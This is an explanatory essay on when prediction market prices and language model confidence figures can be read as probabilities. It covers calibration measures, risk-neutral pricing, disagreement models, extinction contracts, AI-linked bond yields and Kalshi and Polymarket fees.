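# When market prices and model outputs should not be read as probabilities

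## Background: prices, model outputs and calibration

Prediction markets are exchanges where people trade contracts about future events, such as who will win an election or whether a central bank will cut its interest rate. Large language models are computer programs that learn to continue text from huge amounts of it, and people now ask them about almost every subject, including the future. Both produce numbers between 0 and 1 that readers interpret as probabilities. Whether that interpretation is correct depends on how each number is produced.

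Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a particular party wins a Senate seat trades at 70 cents, and a language model asked about the same outcome says it is 70% sure the party will win. To be a probability in the full sense, each number would have to be consistent with other numbers from the same source, match how often such events happen, and help distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. A number can meet any one of these conditions and fail the others.

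### From an order book to a percentage

A binary contract pays $1 if a stated event occurs and nothing otherwise. Traders call this the Yes contract; a No contract pays $1 if the event does not occur. Someone who buys Yes at 70 cents risks 70 cents to win 30. If p is the real-world probability, meaning the chance that the event occurs, the buyer earns p − 0.70 dollars on average, before fees. Kalshi, one of the two largest exchanges for such contracts, uses this arithmetic to argue that prices can be read as probabilities. Its argument is that people buy when the contract looks cheap and sell when it looks expensive, so the price should settle near the probability that balances the two.

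Traders, not the exchange, set the price by posting offers in an order book, a list of all open offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks). A maker is a trader whose offer waits in the book, and a taker is a trader who accepts a waiting offer. Takers trade immediately but at a less favorable price, because they must buy at the lowest ask or sell at the highest bid. The gap between those two prices is the spread. A new contract has no price until two offers match. For example, if one trader bids 60 cents for Yes and another bids 40 cents for No, the exchange takes their combined dollar and issues one contract of each kind.

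A prediction market may display a percentage that differs from the price at which anyone can currently trade. Under the heading "Prices Are Probabilities", Polymarket explains that it displays the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask. If the best bid is 34 cents and the best ask is 40, the site shows 37%, although a buyer would pay 40 cents and a seller would receive 34. If the gap is wider than 10 cents, the site instead shows the last traded price, however old it is. A displayed 70% may therefore mean that traders are bidding 66 cents and asking 74, or that somebody paid 70 cents some time ago.

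Most people who see these numbers never trade on them. About 75% of visitors to Kalshi's site only check the odds, according to company data in CBS News' *Kalshi debuts a midterm election hub that relies on real-money bets* (July 2026). Many more people see the odds in the news. CNN, CNBC, Dow Jones and Yahoo Finance are among the publishers that have made deals with the exchanges since November 2025, according to CJR's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026). Before the 2026 midterm elections, CNN's chief data analyst, Harry Enten, cited Kalshi for a 14% "chance" that the Republicans would hold the House.

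The media ethicist Vincent argues in *The Media Needs to Dig Deeper Into the Value Claims* that a price is an average of bettors' beliefs, weighted by the money they commit, and that viewers mistake it for something else. That is a roughly fair description of what goes into a price, but it leaves open whether the price is accurate, since such an average might still match how often events happen. There is some evidence that these prices forecast well. A Federal Reserve paper, summarised in February 2026 in Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper*, found that Kalshi's prices did about as well as the consensus of professional forecasters on core inflation and unemployment, and better on headline inflation.

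### The two numbers of a language model

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. A model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again.

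A token probability is the probability a model assigns to a particular piece of text coming next, given the text so far. For example, if the text so far is the question about the Senate seat followed by "Answer:", the model might give the token "Yes" a probability of 0.70. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of their successive token probabilities. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens.

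Verbalized confidence is a probability written in a model's answer, as in "I am 70% sure". The model generates the tokens in "70%" the same way it generates any other text, so the figure need not match the token probability of the answer it describes.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show how far an answer's token probability can diverge from the model's stated confidence in it. They asked five open models for a best guess and the probability that it was correct, on four sets of questions. They then held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the answer's token probability after different preceding texts. The average over all answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers. A token probability therefore depends on the preceding text and is incomplete when quoted without it.

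Training affects both numbers. Pre-training yields a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, stress that its objective does not include being right. A good textbook may print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, and a base model that continues an exam question in the same way is doing what it was trained to do. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. In the usual sequence, described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers first train the model to imitate good answers, then to produce the sort of answers people prefer in side-by-side comparisons, and finally to succeed at tasks whose results a program can check. None of these steps, in their standard form, rewards a model for writing "70%" on the questions it gets right 70% of the time.

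### Coherence, calibration and informativeness

Numbers are coherent if they obey the rules of probability across related statements, whether or not they are accurate. The traditional argument for coherence uses bets. Suppose someone considers 70 cents a fair price for a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and 40 cents a fair price for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A second person can sell them both contracts for $1.10 and pay out only $1 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, prices expose their owner to a sure loss of this kind if and only if they break the rules of probability.

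Coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate, however. A forecaster who says every morning that the Sahara has a 99% chance of rain and a 1% chance of staying dry is coherent, because the two probabilities add up to 100%.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If market prices are calibrated, 70% of the contracts that trade at 70 cents should pay out. For language models, calibration usually concerns whether an answer is correct, so 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be right.

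A single outcome can't show whether market prices are well calibrated. If they are, favourites priced at 70% should still lose about three times in ten. After Spencer Pratt lost the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, some right-wing influencers presented the odds as evidence of fraud because prediction markets had favoured him to advance, according to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026).

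Even an extremely well-calibrated forecast may be of little use. A forecaster who always states the base rate, the long-run share of days on which it rains, is calibrated but nearly useless, as the statistician Dawid pointed out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). Foster and Hart give a starker example in *Calibeating* (2023), in which it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0%, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the alternating forecast is informative, meaning that it separates rainy days from dry ones. Foster and Hart also recall a result that Foster and Rakesh Vohra published in 1998. Some procedures generate calibrated forecasts no matter what the weather turns out to be, so a good calibration record does not prove any knowledge of the weather.

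### Belief and frequency

Many philosophers use "probability" in another sense, to mean a person's degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Bruno de Finetti's analysis, in which your degree of belief in an event is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if it happens. A binary contract looks like this bet, which may be why people so readily read prices as probabilities. But the analysis counts the payout in utility, meaning how much it is worth to the person, while exchanges pay in dollars, and a dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a billionaire. People may also bet to disguise their opinion, or have one price for buying and another for selling.

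A belief can be sincere and coherent without matching any frequency. Dawid considered a coherent forecaster who gives a probability each day and learns the outcome before giving the next. He proved that such a forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however bad their record so far, so this certainty can't be used to check their calibration.

A number can also match frequencies although nobody believes it. For example, a price of 70 cents may lie between the estimates of traders who would say 50% and traders who would say 90%. Similarly, one can test a language model's numbers against outcomes without first deciding whether language models have beliefs.

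Dawid was also wary of talk about the "true" probability of rain on a particular day. Giving it a frequency meaning would require picking out the past days that matched it in every relevant respect, and two forecasters might never agree on which days those were. The same problem applies to p for a single election. In practice, then, the claim that a price differs from p is a claim about averages over many similar contracts, and its reliability depends on how those contracts are grouped.

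### Measuring the error

A reliability diagram makes calibration visible. One sorts the forecasts into bins, for instance all those between 0.6 and 0.7, and plots the share of events that occurred in each bin against the average forecast there. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Overconfident numbers are too close to 0 or 1: events forecast at 0.90 happen 80% of the time, events forecast at 0.10 happen 20% of the time, and the curve is flatter than the diagonal. Underconfident numbers are too close to 50%, and the curve is steeper. (Papers on language models often plot only the confidence in a chosen answer and count every point below the diagonal as overconfident. For an event forecast at 0.10, that shortcut gives the wrong label.)

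A calibration diagram depends a good deal on which forecasts it pools. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) drew these diagrams for Kalshi's contracts on ice hockey games. Trades made between 30 minutes and four hours before the close lay on the diagonal. In the last ten minutes, contracts priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never paid out, and those in the upper half of the price range nearly always did. These late prices were severely underconfident. A single diagram for all trades would have mixed the two patterns.

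Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by the number of forecasts in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |f_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b, N the total number, f_b the share of events that occurred and c_b the average forecast. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports ECE values between 0.04 and 0.10 for the token probabilities of six base models on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. ECE shifts somewhat with the choice of bins, and the base-rate forecaster gets a perfect score of zero.

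Distances between probabilities are easier to compare in logits. The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). It is 0 at 50%, about 0.85 at 70% and about 2.20 at 90%, and it grows without limit as p approaches 100%. The logit of 1−p is minus the logit of p, so 30% is about −0.85. Kalshi's guide mistakenly describes a move from 20 to 30 cents as a much larger shift in risk than a move from 70 to 80. Both moves are 0.54 in logits, and they have to be equal because Yes going from 20 to 30 cents is the same thing as No going from 80 to 70. The percentage change in the price of Yes does differ between the two moves.

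The Brier score measures calibration and informativeness together. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If seven of ten contracts priced at 0.70 win, each winner contributes (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 and each loser contributes 0.70² = 0.49. The sum is 7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49 = 2.10, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.21.

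Foster and Hart split this score into two parts that add up to it. The calibration part is the average squared distance between each forecast and the frequency in its bin. The refinement part is the variance of outcomes inside the bins, which is low when a forecaster has sorted events well. Here are four ways of forecasting the same ten contracts:

| Forecast | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
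|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 for all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 for all ten | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 for all ten | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 for the seven winners, 0.10 for the three losers | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The forecast of 0.70 has no calibration error, but the forecast in the bottom row is far better despite having some. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best score on average by reporting what they believe.

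Ten contracts are too few to conclude much. If the events are independent, exactly seven wins will occur about 27% of the time when each event has a real chance of 0.70, and about 12% of the time when each is a coin toss. Serious tests need hundreds or thousands of outcomes. Outside researchers can assemble outcomes for market prices from trade records, as Moshrefi did with 23 million trades. Model developers publish much less. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

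## Risk premia and disagreement: why prices differ from probabilities even without fees

Even if an exchange charged no fees and every trader knew the real-world probability of an event, the price of a contract on it could still differ from that probability. A dollar is worth more to its owner in a recession, when many people have lost income or savings, than in a boom, so traders will pay extra for contracts that pay out in bad times. When traders disagree about the probability, the price also depends on how much each of them bets, as well as on what they believe.

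### Risk-neutral probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a recession begins within the next few months. Traders value a dollar at m1 in a recession and at m0 otherwise. These two values make up the pricing kernel, which in general has one value for each state of the world.

The contract pays out with probability p, so traders value it at p·m1. They value a dollar that arrives in either case at p·m1 + (1−p)·m0. Over a few months interest hardly matters, and a sure dollar costs about a dollar. The price of the contract is therefore the ratio of the two values:

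q = p·m1 / (p·m1 + (1−p)·m0)

This is the risk-neutral probability. It equals p if traders are indifferent to risk, because then m1 = m0. *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (Chen and Kay, 2026) describes risk-neutral probabilities as normalized state prices, meaning the prices of a dollar in each state, scaled to add up to 1. They obey all the rules of probability, so a coherence check can't distinguish q from p.

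Suppose traders know that the real-world probability of a recession is 0.20, and a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to them in a recession as otherwise. Then the price of a Yes contract that pays $1 in a recession is q = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.80), or about 27 cents. Someone who buys Yes gets back only 20 cents on average, but may be happy to do so because, like fire insurance, the contract pays out when money is most needed. Someone who buys No at 73 cents gets back 80 cents on average, a gain of about 10%, in return for taking the risk of losing money in a recession. Neither trader is making a mistake.

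The effect is simplest in odds. Dividing q by 1−q gives

q / (1−q) = (m1 / m0) × p / (1−p)

so the kernel multiplies the odds by a constant, or equivalently adds ln(m1/m0) to the logit. With a ratio of 1.5, a real-world probability of 2% becomes a price of 3 cents, 50% becomes 60 cents and 90% becomes 93 cents. If the event tends to come with good times, the ratio is below 1 and the contract is too cheap.

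A ratio of 1.5 is probably too high for most recessions. Economists often assume that people have logarithmic utility, which means that a 1% gain in wealth is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to wealth, and traders would have to lose a third of their wealth in a recession to produce a ratio of 1.5. If they lost 3%, the contract would cost 20.5 cents instead of 27. More cautious traders facing the same loss would pay a larger premium.

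### When the premium should be large

The gap between price and probability depends on how the event is related to the value of money:

q − p = Cov(m, event) / E[m]

Here "event" is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not, Cov is the covariance and E[m] is the average value of a dollar. Uncertainty alone doesn't create a premium. A bet on a coin toss has none, even though the result is as uncertain as possible, because the result is unrelated to anybody's wealth.

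Contracts on most ice hockey games, film awards and temperature readings should therefore have almost no risk premium. Some people have a stake in these outcomes, but the stakes can cancel out. *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) notes that, under logarithmic utility, stakes don't bias the price if they average zero across traders and are unrelated to traders' beliefs. A recession is different because it makes most people poorer at the same time.

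Elections are somewhere in between. *Market Probabilities are NOT Real Probabilities*, an essay on the trading blog TheLogbook, considers investors who all agree on a candidate's chances and expect that candidate to be good for the stock market. Investors who own a lot of stock can protect themselves by buying contracts on the opponent, which pushes the price of the market-friendly candidate below their probability of winning. The gap widens if investors become more risk-averse or decide the election matters more for stocks, so the price can move even if nobody has changed their mind about the candidate's chances.

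### Evidence from Kalshi's economic contracts

Inflation and unemployment affect nearly everyone, so contracts on them are a natural place to look for risk premia. The Federal Reserve study that compared Kalshi's forecasts with those of professionals, *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), also looked for risk premia in these contracts.

Kalshi prices can be turned into full probability distributions. Kalshi sells contracts that pay out if a number ends up above some threshold, so the difference between the prices for two neighbouring thresholds is the price of a bet that the number ends up above the lower threshold but not the higher one. In July 2025, for example, the contract on the upper limit of the Fed's interest rate target being above 4.00% that December had last traded at 40 cents, and the one for above 4.25% at 22 cents. The difference implies an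 18% risk-neutral probability that the upper limit would be exactly 4.25%.

Some contracts had not traded for days, and stale prices can produce impossible results such as a negative probability. Diercks and colleagues carried old prices forward and built each distribution outward from its most likely value, so that stale prices at the extremes could not distort the centre. They also tried the midpoint between bid and ask, which Polymarket displays, but this made the forecasts less reliable, probably because spreads on unlikely outcomes can be very wide.

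To test whether these distributions match real-world frequencies, they used the probability integral transform. For each release of, say, the unemployment rate, the transform gives the probability that the distribution had assigned to outcomes at or below the published figure. If the distributions are calibrated, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth below 0.1 and half below 0.5. Too many low probabilities would mean that the prices had put too much weight on high unemployment.

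Diercks and colleagues measured the departure from an even spread by both the largest gap and the sum of squared gaps. The table gives the p-values, which are the chances of a departure at least this large if the distributions were calibrated.

| Variable | Release day, largest gap | Release day, squared gaps | 28 days before, largest gap | 28 days before, squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
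| Headline inflation | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Core inflation (without food and energy) | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The results for unemployment and headline inflation are borderline. Low values of both occurred slightly more often than prices implied, so contracts on high inflation and high unemployment were somewhat overpriced. Diercks and colleagues see this as some evidence of risk premia, but consider the distributions fairly well calibrated overall.

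The theory predicts this direction, but I would not put much weight on the explanation. These variables are published monthly and the data go back only to about 2022, so each test uses a few dozen outcomes. Traders may simply have expected more inflation and unemployment in those years than occurred. A single monthly release also changes most people's wealth very little, which should keep m1/m0 close to 1.

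Contracts that cover a whole year are more likely to carry a large premium. During 2025, Kalshi's prices for inflation above 4% and for a shrinking economy were much higher than the probabilities in surveys of professional forecasters. The gap is consistent with a premium on bad outcomes, but Diercks and colleagues point out that Kalshi's amateur traders may just disagree with the professionals.

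Hedging is easier to see in options on SOFR, an interest rate for overnight loans backed by US government bonds. Large institutions dominate this market, and many of them own bonds that lose value if interest rates stay high. For the last quarter of 2025, the option prices implied that the most likely outcome was no rate cut, while Kalshi's prices put more weight on a cut of a quarter of a percentage point. A New York Fed survey also put more weight on cuts than the options did. Diercks and colleagues suggest that institutions had bid up the options that would protect them. But part of the difference arose because SOFR was about 0.06 percentage points higher than the rate that Kalshi's contracts track.

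Prices can differ from frequencies even without a risk premium. *Are Prediction Market Prices Probabilities?* (Yang, 2026) estimated the average gap on 290,730 contracts and questions from six platforms. On the real-money exchanges, an event with a 10% chance typically traded at about 13.5 cents. The gap had the same sign but was larger on Metaculus, Good Judgment and INFER, where forecasters stake only their reputation, so risk aversion about money can't explain it there. The estimated gap also makes Yes contracts more expensive in general, whereas a pricing kernel should raise some prices and lower others, depending on whether the event is good or bad for traders' wealth.

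### Contracts on human extinction

The gap between q and p is largest when nobody can use the payout. Suppose a contract pays $1 if humanity goes extinct by 2100. Nobody would be alive to spend the dollar, so m1 = 0, and the formula gives q = 0 for any p below 1. Even a trader who thought extinction was 90% likely would have no reason to buy at one cent and should be happy to sell, because the buyer's cent is worth something today and the seller will never have to pay in a world where the payment matters. A price near zero therefore contains no information about the risk.

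*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) considers both "doom", in which AI kills everyone, and "bliss", in which AI makes people so rich that extra money is useless. The pricing kernel is zero after either one, so asset prices can't be used to tell them apart.

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a way around this in an online post in January 2023, and expanded it that November into *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They look at real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates on long-term bonds. People who expect to be dead or vastly richer in 30 years have little reason to save for then. They save less and borrow more, which should push real interest rates up today.

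A simplified version of Andrews and Farboodi's formula shows how strong the effect could be. With logarithmic utility and steady growth, the real interest rate r satisfies

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g) / (1 − δ)

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the yearly growth of consumption and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With 1% impatience, 2% growth and no extinction risk, r is about 3%. If growth rises to 30% a year, the threshold that Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, r rises to about 31%. If growth stays at 2% but the chance of extinction is 10% a year, r is more than 14%.

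Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low in January 2023. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. Their paper also found that higher real rates tended to come before higher growth, using inflation-linked bonds from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, along with surveys of expected inflation from 89 countries.

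Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", so its effect on interest rates isn't clear. The investment firm PIMCO argues that AI could lower real rates for some years, because worried people save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete for wealth because it will determine how much AI labour they control. It finds that this competition can raise rates substantially before the technology arrives, so rates could be high for a reason other than growth or extinction.

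I think the most serious objection is that investors who disagree with the market have little to gain by correcting it. Someone who is sure that the world will end in ten years can profit only by borrowing money and spending it now. Banks limit how much any one person can borrow, so a few people with this belief would barely move the price of government bonds. An investor who bets on rising interest rates may do better if others adopt the same view before the world ends, but a bet that pays off only at the end is useless to the investor, as is the extinction contract.

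Andrews and Farboodi studied bond yields around 15 major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In their model, this means investors lowered their expectations of growth, their probability of doom or bliss, or both. The result is statistically significant only if the release dates were effectively random with respect to other news, which is a demanding assumption with 15 events.

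Real rates have since risen, and by August 2026 they were at their highest in more than a decade across major economies as AI companies and governments sold more bonds, according to *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the rise in ten-year US rates since February came from real rates rather than expected inflation. The 30-year US real rate passed 3%, according to the Chinese market report *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (金融界, 2026).

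The premise of the 2023 argument, that long-term real rates are low, no longer holds. But 3% is also the rate the formula above gives for ordinary growth and no AI catastrophe. The causes of the rise are also disputed. *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually* (Klein, 2026) attributes it to confidence in growth, while the bond sales that Robertson describes would raise rates whatever investors thought about AI's long-term effects. In October 2026, yields fell after an AI scare, and *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) linked the fall to fears about growth. Because so many things affect interest rates, they are a poor measure of beliefs about AI.

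### What a price reveals when traders disagree

Suppose the event has no effect on anyone's wealth, so there is no risk premium of the kind described above, but traders disagree about its probability. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) showed that the price need not equal their average belief.

Manski's traders are indifferent to risk. Each has a fixed betting budget, unrelated to their beliefs, and spends all of it on whichever side looks cheap. Write π for the price of Yes (here only a symbol, not 3.14). A trader with a budget of $1 whose belief is above π buys 1/π Yes contracts, and one whose belief is below π buys 1/(1−π) No contracts. Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract. If s is the share of traders with beliefs above the price, then

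s / π = (1−s) / (1−π)

and the only solution is s = π. A price of 60 cents therefore means that 60% of traders think the probability is higher than 0.60 and 40% think it is lower. It doesn't say how much higher or lower.

This leaves a wide range for the average belief. It is highest if the 60% are certain that the event will occur and the other 40% hold beliefs just below 0.60, which gives 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.84. It is lowest if the 60% hold beliefs just above 0.60 and the other 40% are certain that the event won't occur, which gives 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.36. In general, the average belief lies between π² and 2π − π². The range is widest at a price of 50 cents and narrow near $0 and $1. At 95 cents, it runs from about 0.90 to just under 1.

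Manski applied this to a 2002 contract on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power in Iraq by June 2003. It traded at 75 cents, which commentators took to mean a 75% probability. Under Manski's assumptions, the average trader's belief could have been anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

### When the price is the average belief

Few people bet their whole budget on a small difference between their belief and the price. *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (Gjerstad, 2004) and *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) replied to Manski with models in which traders bet more the further their beliefs are from the price.

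Take a trader with wealth y who believes that the event has probability b. If this trader has logarithmic utility, they choose the number of Yes contracts x that maximizes

b·ln(y + x(1−π)) + (1−b)·ln(y − xπ)

The first term covers the case where the event occurs and each contract gains 1−π, and the second covers the case where it doesn't and each contract loses π. Setting the derivative to zero and solving for x gives

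x = y(b − π) / (π(1−π))

Demand is proportional to wealth and to the difference between belief and price. A negative x means that the trader sells Yes, which is the same as buying No. Purchases and sales must cancel, so the sum of y(b − π) over all traders has to be zero, and therefore

π = Σ y·b / Σ y

The price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If wealth is unrelated to beliefs, the price is the unweighted average, whatever the distribution of beliefs.

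Two traders are enough to compare the models. Suppose they have $100 each and believe that the probability is 0.80 and 0.40. With logarithmic utility the price is 60 cents, and the optimist buys about 83 contracts from the pessimist. With Manski's risk-neutral traders the price is 50 cents, since half the traders must be above it. (*Market Probabilities are NOT Real Probabilities* gives 67 cents for the logarithmic case, but this is an error. At that price both traders would risk the same number of dollars, but the pessimist would want to sell twice as many contracts as the optimist wanted to buy.)

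If the optimist has $300 instead of $100, the price with logarithmic utility rises to 70 cents although nobody's belief has changed. He and Treich express this as a correction to the average belief:

price = average belief + Cov(belief, wealth) / average wealth

In the example, the average belief is 0.60, the covariance is 20 and average wealth is 200, which gives 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70.

### How much the assumptions matter

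He and Treich also proved how special the logarithmic case is. Even if everyone has the same wealth, logarithmic utility is the only kind of risk-averse utility for which the price equals the average belief for every possible distribution of beliefs. For any other kind, some pattern of disagreement will break the equality. (Beliefs that are spread symmetrically around 50% are safe with other kinds too, as long as only one price balances the market.)

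The direction of the error depends on how cautious traders are. Economists measure caution with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for Manski's traders, 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for more cautious people. For symmetric distributions of beliefs, He and Treich show that a coefficient below 1 puts the price closer to 50 cents than the average belief is, and a coefficient above 1 puts it further away. Disagreement can therefore contribute to the favorite–longshot bias or produce the reverse.

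Moderate disagreement causes only a small error. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated traders whose beliefs were spread evenly over 10 percentage points, the price was usually within one percentage point of the average belief, except when the traders were risk-neutral. The errors were larger when beliefs were more spread out and when the price was close to 0 or 1. They therefore described Manski's model as a worst case.

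Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried to check with data whether the price is a good guide to the average belief. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that 62% of people thought Bush was more likely to win. They calculated which distributions of beliefs could produce both numbers. Depending on the assumptions, the average belief about Bush's chance of winning was between 0.54 and 0.59, so the price was a good guide to it.

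A football forecasting contest provided a larger dataset of 1.4 million probability estimates. Average estimates were close to market prices, but the prices were somewhat more extreme, as expected if traders have a risk-aversion coefficient of about 5. This is useful evidence against Manski's model if contestants and traders have similar beliefs. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also excluded the roughly 40% of contestants who often answered 0 or 100%, whose beliefs would affect prices most if they traded.

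I find the logarithmic model more realistic than Manski's, provided that y means a betting budget. If y meant total wealth, the trader who puts the probability at 0.80 and sees a price of 60 cents would stake half their wealth, but the median transaction on Kalshi was $35 (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026, *Makers and Takers*). If y is a betting budget, the weights in the average are the amounts people are prepared to bet, which may have little to do with how rich or well informed they are.

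The assumption that budgets are unrelated to beliefs is harder to defend, since one large trader with an unusual opinion can violate it. Wolfers and Zitzewitz note that weighting by wealth might even improve forecasts if accurate traders become richer over time. This is plausible in markets where the same people trade for years, but less so in a market on a single election that attracts many newcomers.

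Both models also assume a single price at which everyone can trade. Bürgi and colleagues describe a Kalshi contract on whether US inflation in April 2025 would exceed 0.3%. Six days before the release, Yes cost 32 cents and No cost 72 cents. Someone who thought the probability was 30% had no reason to accept either offer, so no single price could represent the average belief as the models require.

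### From average belief to real-world probability

Even a perfect measure of traders' average belief could still be a poor estimate of p. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) defends prediction markets on the related ground that their supporters claim prices predict events well, not that they equal average beliefs. It adds that Manski's argument doesn't show that any other way of combining opinions predicts better.

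Whether the average is the best estimate depends on why traders disagree. If each trader's belief is the true probability plus random error, averaging cancels the errors, and this is the case Wolfers and Zitzewitz have in mind. Traders may instead have different evidence. Suppose two traders start at 50%, and each then learns something that would justify 80% on its own. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, each multiplies the odds by 4, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. But each trader has seen only one piece and still believes 80%, so with logarithmic utility the contract costs 80 cents.

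## Fees, locked capital and settlement rules

The traders in Manski's model, like those in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's, act on any gap between their belief and the price, however small. On a real exchange, they would pay a fee and leave their money with the exchange until the contract paid out, so many small gaps wouldn't be worth trading on.

### The band of beliefs at which nobody trades

Until April 2025, Kalshi charged only takers. For each contract bought at price P, in dollars, the fee was

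fee = 0.07 × P × (1−P)

Kalshi describes its fee as a percentage of expected earnings, meaning the possible gain (1−P) times the probability implied by the price (P). The fee is highest at 50 cents, where it is 1.75 cents. A trader who buys Yes at 50 cents pays 51.75 cents and makes money on average only if the event's chance is above 51.75%. A No contract costs the same, so buying it makes sense only if the chance is below 48.25%. Traders who put the chance between these figures have no reason to accept an offer, even if there is no spread.

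The spread between the bid and the ask widens the band. If the best bid for Yes is B and the best ask is A, the band runs from B − fee(B) to A + fee(A). In the inflation contract from Bürgi and colleagues, the bid was 28 cents and the ask was 32, so the band ran from 26.6% to 33.5%. The spread accounts for 4 of these 6.9 percentage points and the fee for the rest. Only $33.60 worth of Yes was available at 32 cents, and a buyer who wanted more had to pay 33 cents for the rest.

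The fee in cents shrinks towards both ends of the price range, but it is a larger share of the price for unlikely events. It is 0.33 cents at prices of both 5 and 95 cents, which is about 6.7% of the lower price but only 0.35% of the higher one. The fee moves the break-even belief by about 0.07 logits at any price.

The band makes a price less precise but doesn't bias it in either direction. If news raises everyone's estimate from 50% to 51%, the last traded price may not move. Traders whose estimates fall inside the band can still post offers, for instance by bidding 29 cents for Yes in the inflation market, but they may never find a taker. Such offers can close the spread, but takers still pay the fee.

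### Fees in late 2026

Kalshi's standard formula for takers has not changed, but makers now pay a quarter of what takers pay, according to *Series*, a guide to Kalshi's contracts by the data company Allium. Each group of contracts can have a multiplier on the standard fee, and Kalshi's *Fees* explains that events such as elections and awards ceremonies often have different rates. For parlays, which pay only if several outcomes all occur, Kalshi began charging makers half the taker rate in August 2026 (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers*).

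Polymarket began charging takers on 15-minute cryptocurrency contracts in January 2026 and extended the fees to most other categories at the end of March, according to Polymarket's *Changelog* (2026). Makers pay nothing. The fee formula has the same form as Kalshi's but uses different coefficients. Until 20 November 2026, these were 0.04 for politics and 0.05 for economics, compared with Kalshi's 0.07. They are now 0.05 for elections and 0.01 for economics. Some brokers charge a flat fee instead. Robinhood charges 2 cents per contract, which InGame (2026), a betting news site, calls expensive on longshots.

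| Exchange or broker | Taker fee at 50 cents | Taker fee at 5 cents | No-trade band around 50 cents, without a spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, standard rate | 1.75 cents | 0.33 cents | 48.25% to 51.75% |
| Polymarket, elections and sports | 1.25 cents | 0.24 cents | 48.75% to 51.25% |
| Polymarket, economics and weather | 0.25 cents | 0.05 cents | 49.75% to 50.25% |
| Polymarket, geopolitics | none | none | none |
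| Robinhood | 2 cents | 2 cents | 48% to 52% |

A flat fee hardly matters on a 50-cent contract but distorts trading in contracts on unlikely events. Kalshi's earlier maker fee was a flat 0.25 cents per contract, so people who bid 1 cent paid a fee equal to a quarter of their stake, as InGame pointed out.

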